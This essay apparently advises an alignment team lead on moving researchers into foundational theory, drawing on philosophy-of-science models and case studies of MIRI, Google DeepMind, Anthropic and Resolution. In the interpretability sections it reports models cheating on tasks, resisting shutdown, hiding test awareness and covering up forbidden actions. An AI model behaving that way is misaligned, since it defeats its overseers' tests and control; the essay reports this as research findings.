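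In real science, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, rather than being shared out by lot. This custom is called the priority rule. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the rule is especially good at spreading researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. That condition holds for finding the structure of a molecule, but less so for alignment, where a second method that works for different reasons would be a valuable backup if the first one failed. Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) describes several ways the rule can go wrong, so that one programme might end up with far more researchers than it should have.

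The priority rule gives researchers little incentive to check premises. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the rule systematically discourages replication, the repetition of earlier studies to see whether their findings hold. Premise checks have much the same problem, because they usually confirm what everyone already assumed. In the break-even example, the premise had a 7.5 per cent chance of being false, and the year-long study had a 30 per cent chance of exposing it if it was. The study therefore had only about a 2 per cent chance of producing a correct finding that would establish a researcher's reputation. An ambitious researcher would avoid such a study even though the field should be willing to run it.

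Funders could offer extra credit or money to offset this. *The Authorship Dilemma* describes a model by Kleinberg and Oren in which research communities may have to over-reward their most important challenges so that somebody solves them. But large rewards can also encourage hasty research. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who rush to publish first and do worse work. A funder who wants careful premise checks should pay for the time rather than offer a prize to whoever finishes first.

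### Giving up too early

Even after people have split between different approaches, a few bad results can lead them all back to the same one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In a medical version of his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then revises that judgment using their own results and those of their contacts.

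Even if the new drug is better, there is about a 46 per cent chance that it works for fewer than 500 of the first 1,000 patients who take it. If every doctor sees those results, they may all return to the old drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some never see the bad results and keep prescribing the new drug. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

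Something similar seems to have happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study relied on a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually revived the idea and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

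Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of values. Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the options were almost equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. For example, if the new drug works 60 per cent of the time, it will almost never look worse than the old one in a trial of 1,000 patients.

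Foundational work on alignment probably resembles the difficult cases, because few people do it, results are rare, and it is hard to tell a good approach from a bad one. But the lead doesn't need to stop the two groups from talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes later models in which well-connected groups do better than isolated ones if people are slow to switch or sometimes learn about the option they aren't pursuing. The lead can arrange both by fixing assignments for an agreed period and having each group report to the other.

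The encyclopedia also describes a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists can occasionally explore the option that looks worse. Each scientist leaves this to the others, so the group explores too little. Alignment researchers who agree that someone should examine the foundations may each be waiting for someone else, and the loss of funding that Wentworth described would reduce the number who don't wait. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps a group diverse can also delay agreement on an approach that works. With a deadline a few years away, that delay could be as harmful as giving up on an approach too early.

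### What the models assume

The split for ten people assumes that the lead knows the chances of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argue that nobody can know such chances in the way Kitcher's model requires. A project rests on assumptions that are either right or wrong. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, had no chance of finding the real principles of chemical reactions, however promising their work looked at the time. A figure such as 0.3 is therefore a subjective estimate, and sensible people may disagree about it.

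Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much this matters by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easier project and a harder one. When the scientists disagreed moderately about how easy each project was, about 2.5 per cent of them chose the wrong one, and stronger disagreement raised this to 7 per cent. Not knowing what others had chosen misplaced far more of them. As the scientists saw less of their colleagues' choices, most moved to the easier project, and eventually nobody worked on the harder one. For the lead, this suggests that finding out what other teams are working on is more useful than refining an estimate of success. But in a simulation of only 50 scientists who disagreed about difficulty, too many chose the harder project, so these results don't reliably show which project a team of ten would overstaff.

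The assumption that direct and foundational work succeed or fail independently is more serious. The chance that at least one succeeds is the chance that direct work succeeds, plus the chance that it fails and foundational work succeeds. The lead therefore needs to know how likely foundational work is to succeed *if direct work fails*. That failure would suggest that alignment is hard for theorists too. If it halves the theorists' chance of success, the best number to move falls from three to two, and the gain falls from 6.7 points to 1.9.

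Kitcher's assumption that only one method can succeed has the opposite effect. With seven people on experiments and three on foundations, the theorists' chance of success would rise from 23 to 49 per cent if the experiments failed. The best number to move would be four, slightly better than three, and the gain would be 19 points. A lead who used Kitcher's formula unchanged would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of moving people. It is better to ask advisers, "If the experiments fail, how likely are these three to succeed?"

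The calculation also treats the ten people as interchangeable. Suppose instead that the two top researchers each contribute twice as much to direct work as an average team member, and the other eight contribute 0.75 times as much each, so the total is still ten. The lead moves three people in every case below.

| Who moves | Effort lost from direct work | Effort gained by foundations | At least one side succeeds |
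|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary researchers | 2.25 | 3 | 64.8% |
| Three ordinary researchers who are half as good at theory | 2.25 | 1.5 | 61.4% |
| Both top researchers and one other, with the top two twice as good at theory | 4.75 | 5 | 62.0% |
| Both top researchers and one other, with all three equally good at theory | 4.75 | 3 | 59.8% |

The best option is to move three ordinary researchers who turn out to be good at theory. But this assumes that they can find a promising direction without a top researcher. If they can't, and the ceiling for foundational work falls from 30 to 15 per cent, the figure in the top row drops to 59.5 per cent, and sending the top two becomes better if they are also exceptional theorists. The main argument for moving top researchers is therefore that ordinary researchers may not find a direction without them. How much this matters depends on whether the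 foundational question already has a clear direction, as a premise check usually does.

People also differ in how they search. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated scientists exploring a landscape of research approaches, in which height represented the importance of what they would find. "Followers" favored approaches others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. Groups of mavericks did far better than groups of followers, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. A lead choosing between two equally able volunteers might therefore prefer the one who tends to avoid approaches others have already tried.

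Weisberg and Muldoon also point out that Kitcher's model suits a race to one definite answer, such as the structure of DNA, whereas most research is cumulative. For example, one group of chemists made new DNA building blocks, another built them into a strand, and a third studied the strand's stability. Alignment is partly a race against a deadline, but a slightly better monitor is useful even if the programme behind it never solves the larger problem. If useful partial results like this make each experimenter worth one extra percentage point, and theorists produce none, the best number of researchers to move falls from three to two.

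### Which inputs change the answer most

In the formula for a premise study, halving *q*, *d*, *a* or *E* halves the gain, so the lead should put the most effort into estimating whichever is least certain. That will often be *E*, which was 20 if only the team relied on the premise and 600 if much of the field did. The lead should estimate the chance of a false alarm next, because even a 1 per cent chance was enough to reverse the decision.

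For the split, the lead can change one input at a time and recalculate.

| Change to the ten-person example | Best number to move | Gain over moving nobody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6.7 points |
| Theorists progress at half the rate | 3 | 3.1 points |
| Ceiling for foundational work is 15%, not 30% | 2 | 1.9 points |
| Ceiling for foundational work is 6.25% | 1 | Less than 0.1 points |
| Ceiling for direct work is 30%, not 60% | 4 | 16.0 points |
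| Others do 40% of the direct work that people leave | 4 | 8.8 points |
| Others do 70% of the direct work that people leave | 6 | 10.7 points |

The best number of researchers to move depends heavily on what share of the work others would do. The two ceilings have a large effect on the gain, but they are hard to estimate because they depend on how difficult alignment is.

The example's 30 per cent ceiling for foundational work may well be too high. The earlier chain of four conditions implied only a 6.25 per cent chance that a theory would be found and used in time. At that ceiling, moving one person makes almost no difference and moving two does harm. Moving one person breaks even at a ceiling of about 6 per cent if nobody covers their work, and a little over 3 per cent if others would do 40 per cent of it. A lead whose own estimate is below the break-even figure that applies should keep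 all ten researchers on experiments, apart from the occasional premise check.

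## Running a foundational programme and knowing when to stop

Suppose the lead's estimates come out above break-even and three people move to theory for two years. Evidence of whether those estimates were right will start to appear within months, but the three theorists will want to interpret it favourably, and colleagues who miss their help may do the opposite. The lead should therefore decide beforehand how the programme will run and what would end it. A few organisations have made comparable moves, in both directions, and have explained what they expected and why they changed course.

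### MIRI's search for better concepts

MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003 and began to focus on theory in 2013. Its researchers wanted to understand *embedded agency*, which is reasoning by a system that is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program is easy to describe because it is separate from the board. An AI system in the real world has no such clean boundary, is much smaller than the world it has to model, and may have to reason about itself.

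MIRI's research aimed for "deconfusion", which Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) describes as getting to the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI didn't expect the answers to tell developers how to build a safe AI. For example, when Soares was ten, he couldn't make sense of the idea that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which students can now simply learn. Soares thought that people were still confused about what it means to "aim" a powerful AI at a goal, and he worried that developers could build such an AI by trial and error without clearing this up.

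The work did produce results, including logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Soares presented it as a clue to how people reason about mathematics when they are unsure, and didn't claim it was a full answer.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, defended the approach in the same update. She wrote that most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane if she didn't have the concept of deconfusion, but that with it she saw people working directly on what looked like the critical problem, with a fighting chance of solving it. Her defence would worry a funder, because it implies that two reasonable people could look at the same theorem and disagree completely about whether MIRI was making progress.

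In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious programme alongside this work. Developers train today's networks by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights a little at a time to reduce errors. Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had ideas for a different foundation for AI that would produce systems people could understand from the start. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, and MIRI decided not to publish the work by default.

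Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem. He believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, whereas the older agenda had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI therefore set out to recruit engineers. But he acknowledged that, for the moment, people had to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

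A year later MIRI still reported steady progress, though with disappointing concrete results. By December 2020 its leaders had lost hope. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky believed in it enough to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because time was short. If a programme is moving too slowly to finish before developers build dangerous systems, its researchers should switch to something with a real chance of success, even if the original idea was sound.

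MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020. Some of the staff on the failed programme left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the research or explored new ideas. Soares and his colleagues were no more hopeful about anyone else's approach, so they stopped without a better alternative.

The 2020 statement doesn't cover all of MIRI's theory. Scott Garrabrant's work on how to divide the world into agent and environment continued in public, as did Vanessa Kosoy's on reasoners that can't represent the true state of the world. A lead who cites MIRI as proof that theory fails is relying on one programme, whose technical details MIRI kept private.

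MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy (MIRI, 2024). In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to policy and communication, hired people for both and began preparing a book.

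One reader of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum had wanted the change it announced for some time and called it rational, timely and humble, but wondered whether people MIRI had recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do a job that needs quite different skills.

A harsher reading is that MIRI hired for a programme before anyone outside could check it, then took three years to find out that its leaders didn't believe in it. In MIRI's defence, three years is a short time for basic research, and many institutions would have kept reporting progress for another ten. Both readings fit the facts, because the private work might have been close to success or hopeless from the start.

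### How MIRI measured its progress

MIRI did more than most organisations to forecast its own progress. Each year a senior researcher predicted how much the staff would achieve in each area, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and later scored the result. *2018 research plans and predictions* (MIRI, 2018) gives these figures for 2016.

| Area | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|
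| Reasoning under logical uncertainty and about the physical world | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a successor more capable than oneself | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating errors | 3 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 3 | 2 |

Two forecasts were exactly right, and the other three were off by three points, two points and one point. In 2018 MIRI merged most of the last three areas into one. The merged area had a prediction of 3 and a score of 4, so the three misses for 2016 became a single miss of one point. MIRI itself warned that the new categories made its forecasts look more accurate than they had been.

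The scores had other weaknesses. Staff graded their own work and judged each year mostly by its most important result. They also left out research they didn't expect to publish soon, which excluded much of the programme that was becoming MIRI's largest. A donor who followed the scores every year would therefore have had little warning that the programme was failing.

### Interpretability teams turn towards practical work

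Interpretability researchers have recently moved in the opposite direction, from fundamental questions to problems in today's models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced one such move in December 2025. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI. It measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which use current models, give a clear result, and stand in for the real goal.

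Part of the reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now cheat on tasks, behave differently when they notice they are being tested and sometimes resist shutdown, which earlier models rarely or never did. The team was also disappointed by how little the ambitious work, its own and other people's, had achieved.

The team's main regret concerned sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers hoped each item would be a concept people could recognise. The team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the original activity and how few items they needed. These measures improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

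The team learned much more when it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from recognisable concepts would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the whole field was putting into them.

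Google DeepMind's favourite example of the new approach comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best version of the pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledged that subtracting the pattern could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, but thought this unlikely.

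The team still allows open-ended exploration, with a time limit, usually two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task that tests their insight. If they can't find one, they drop the project or take one fixed-length extension, ideally after talking to someone who isn't working on it.

A project Lindsey supervised is a good argument against applying that limit everywhere. It began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, until they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask a measurable question, such as whether strengthening that direction makes the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind replied that Lindsey's team can relax the rules because it has excellent research taste and early access to models that nobody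 else has studied.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change during 2026 and announced it in December. The team had long aimed to explain the full mechanisms of neural networks, but it now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic needs people to investigate real incidents in which models have attacked other people's systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers also worry that they will soon learn less by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

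The team also had new tools that worked without a complete explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. The reconstruction gets worse if the description leaves out something important, so training favours more informative descriptions. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

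### What the practical turn might cost

A commenter named Richard made the sharpest objection to Google DeepMind's move. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. He also thought that much of the safety field had stopped even trying to solve alignment. MIRI's leaders had at least known what they were giving up, he wrote, but newcomers might abandon fundamental understanding before learning that anyone could aim for it.

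Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest steps. In his view, methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance. Richard then clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, but he considered practical work a bet on getting lucky and thought it could easily do harm.

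The Google DeepMind team agreed that some of the field should do open-ended science, but expects curiosity to attract too many researchers to it anyway, since many of them enjoy that work most. Wentworth believes almost the reverse, that researchers drift away from hard problems towards tractable ones. Both can happen at once, because an appealing problem can also be tractable. Someone who spends a year improving an autoencoder's accuracy may be following curiosity too far and also avoiding a harder problem.

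Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after Google DeepMind's post, that ambitious research can still get feedback. He proposed testing an explanation by replacing part of a network's activity with what the explanation predicts, then checking whether the network still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and tighten them as their methods improve.

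Gao had evidence of real progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels at 64 per head. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new networks to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. A commenter doubted that anyone could ever understand a large model completely, because it contains more detail than a person can keep in mind.

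Some researchers may have given up on studying neurons directly for the wrong reason. They built sparse autoencoders because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, making direct study impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network that seemed to store the concept of a car in neurons that detect dogs, so that later neurons could read it back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published another such circuit.

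When Cammarata retrained the old network with ordinary improvements to its design, he could easily interpret at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer. In the original, he could interpret almost none. In early checks on a language model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and about 90 per cent of them seemed to have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how strictly one defines "one job". testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

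If he is right, the disappointing autoencoders showed only that one method was poor, and researchers went too far in concluding that full understanding was out of reach. Doctors made the same kind of mistake when they gave up on ulcer bacteria after a study that used an unsuitable stain. In 2020, two people might have been able to check the premise in six weeks by looking for a second circuit like the one with the car, before the field spent years on tools for untangling neurons that may have needed little untangling.

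### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution is the newest large effort focused on theory. Senior people from UK AISI and Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. They include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet, who had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

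Resolution thinks no single approach is likely to succeed, so it will pursue several. It will use complexity theory to study how people can supervise more capable systems. Its other areas are how networks learn, game theory, estimates of very unlikely failures, and the "personas" that models adopt. The founders hope that one success would give developers reasons for confidence before training a superintelligence. They also hope to combine partial successes, and they argue that theory makes it safer to automate research because proofs can expose bad results.

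Many approaches in one organisation could compete for one leader's attention. To avoid this, each area will have a director who reports to Irving and has substantial freedom over research, culture and hiring. If Soares is right that top researchers rarely speed each other up, this structure loses little, because it doesn't require them to share a plan. But it won't produce the combinations its founders want if the directors ignore one another.

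The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They stayed independent partly because they may discover that alignment is very difficult and want to be free to say so loudly. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent problems would have drawn them into the same work.

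UK AISI's alignment team had already paid for alignment research elsewhere through its £30 million Alignment Project. Resolution will instead hire experienced people directly, and it admits that this may worsen the shortage of researchers who can help found new teams. It has no current plans to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, which could leave newcomers with fewer openings. UK AISI also loses some of the people Resolution gains, whereas Murfet's original move from pure mathematics took no one away from other alignment work.

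Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has since given Resolution a $160 million grant, six weeks after their first conversation. The unconditional part is $108 million, nearly fifteen times what MIRI spent in 2020. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions protect the funder from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but they would not stop the money if Resolution hired 80 excellent people who discovered nothing. The founders will face a harder test later, because they plan to seek larger sums only after showing that partly automated theory works.

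Resolution's results are not yet available, so its grant shows only that a major funder finds the argument for theory convincing, as Christiano does.

### Milestones that a programme can miss

These cases are weak evidence for any rule. Each organisation was reporting on itself, and nobody knows what would have happened if MIRI had continued or Google DeepMind had not changed course. The two interpretability teams also influenced each other, since Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's post. Even three independent failures without clear milestones would prove little, because if half of all research programmes lack them, whether they succeed or fail, three failures would all lack them one time in eight by chance. The rules still make sense because each also has a plausible reason, and most take little time to follow.

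The lead should set milestones before the programme starts, choosing ones that a failing programme would probably miss. Neither MIRI's self-marked scores nor Google DeepMind's autoencoder measurements met this standard, because both could look good while the programme got no closer to its goal. Google DeepMind now asks whether success on a task would change its researchers' minds about the larger goal.

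Suppose the lead gives the theory programme a 30 per cent chance of being able to work at all. A milestone such as "write three papers" is nearly useless for testing this, because a programme that can work might pass it 95 per cent of the time and one that can't might pass it 90 per cent of the time. Passing would raise the lead's estimate only from 30 to 31 per cent.

For theorists who hope to predict failures, a better milestone might be a test after six months. The experimenters train ten small networks and measure how often each one fails, without telling the theorists the results. The theorists must then predict at least seven of the ten rates to within a factor of two, using less computing power than the measurements did. Suppose a programme that can work would pass 70 per cent of the time, and one that can't would pass 20 per cent of the time. Passing would then raise the chance that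 the programme can work from 30 to 60 per cent, and missing would lower it to 14 per cent.

If the theorists also missed a second, equally hard milestone, the chance would fall to just under 6 per cent. The lead can use these figures as the ceiling for foundational work in the earlier ten-person calculation. The best number of people on theory then drops from three to two after one miss, and to zero after two.

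The second miss is weaker evidence against the programme if both misses have the same innocent cause, such as former experimenters still learning the subject. Suppose a programme that can work has a 50 per cent chance of missing again after one miss, instead of 30 per cent. Two misses would then leave a 9 per cent chance that the programme can work, and the lead should keep one person on it.

MIRI's case also suggests a limit to the rule that theorists should stay in contact with experiments. Its programme from 2017 included plenty of software, which staff wrote to test their own intuitions, and it still failed. Experiments help most when someone other than the theorists can score the result. The lead could ask the seven experimenters to set the test, since they know how real models behave and have no stake in the theory.

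Contact with experiments can also narrow a programme too soon. The project on the assistant character would probably have failed if its researchers had needed a measurable task from the first day. The theorists should therefore have an initial period, perhaps two months, when they don't have to produce results.

### Paying in stages

Staged funding helps enforce the milestones. Google DeepMind's time limits do this on a small scale and the conditional part of Resolution's grant does it on a very large one, though neither has a long enough record to show that it works. MIRI's experience indirectly supports staged funding. Its leaders, who had designed the research, also decided when to end it, and no payment depended on a result that outsiders could see.

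Running a programme in stages can also lead to stopping a good one. Suppose three people plan to spend two years on theory, a total of six researcher-years, and the lead reviews the work after six months. With the same invented figures as before, the lead could choose among three policies.

| Policy | Researcher-years used, on average | Promising programmes ended by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 6.0 | None |
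| Stop after one missed milestone | 3.1 | 30% |
| Allow one six-month extension, then stop | 4.6 | 9% |

Stopping a programme at its first missed target saves nearly half the research time but ends three promising programmes in ten. Allowing one extension adds a year and a half of research time on average and rescues most of them. That seems worthwhile when a working theory would be worth far more than a few years of experiments. It is less so if the deadline is so close that a programme six months behind schedule can't finish anyway.

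Before the work begins, the lead should name someone outside the team to decide whether the theorists have met their milestone. The theorists can dispute the decision, but they shouldn't be able to redefine the milestone after missing it. If they discover that they chose the wrong milestone, they can propose a new one for the next stage, but the miss still counts.

### A way back to experiments

Researchers find it easier to admit failure when they have other work to go back to. At MIRI, people whose skills suited the abandoned research left. Google DeepMind's team had an easier transition, because people who had spent years studying the insides of models could use the same skills to investigate misbehaviour. This difference, like the pivot penalty, supports starting with foundational questions close to the researchers' previous work.

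The lead can make the return easier by keeping each person's post open and having them spend one day a week with their old team. For three theorists, those days move the equivalent of 0.6 of a full-time researcher from theory to direct work. They should also shorten the three months of catching up after the theorists return. A researcher who needs long stretches of unbroken thought might do better with one full week in five.

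The lead should also wait to hire for the theory programme until it has passed a milestone. Soares thought in 2018 that MIRI's work was ready for many more engineers, and two years later MIRI had to find other things for its staff to do. If the three theorists want help in their first six months, they can borrow an experimenter for a few weeks.

Stopping should mean moving to a specific next project. MIRI's leaders ended their programme while still looking for a better one, which may have been right for people who expected every known approach to fail. The lead's team is in a better position, because its monitors and tests will still need people. Every six months, the lead can write down the best experiment each theorist would run if the programme ended that day. That experiment may become more valuable as models change, so the lead might end the programme even if it has missed none of its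 targets.

### Publishing what failed

When MIRI announced that its programme had failed, readers learned that experienced people had lost hope, but not which step had failed, so another team could unknowingly spend three years on the same idea. Google DeepMind's account of its autoencoders was much more useful because it listed the predictions that had turned out false and the tasks the autoencoders still did well. Cammarata could reopen the question of tangled neurons because the original circuit was public.

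Some results may be too dangerous to publish because they would help developers build more capable systems. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly after checking for such dangers, and it counts evidence that alignment is hard as a success. The lead could adopt the same policy and set aside two weeks for the theorists to report on a failed programme as part of the job. They would describe what they tried, where it failed and what discovery would make it worth trying again. Someone outside the team should then read the report and try to explain the failure back to them, because a gap in that explanation usually means that the next team would fail in the same way.
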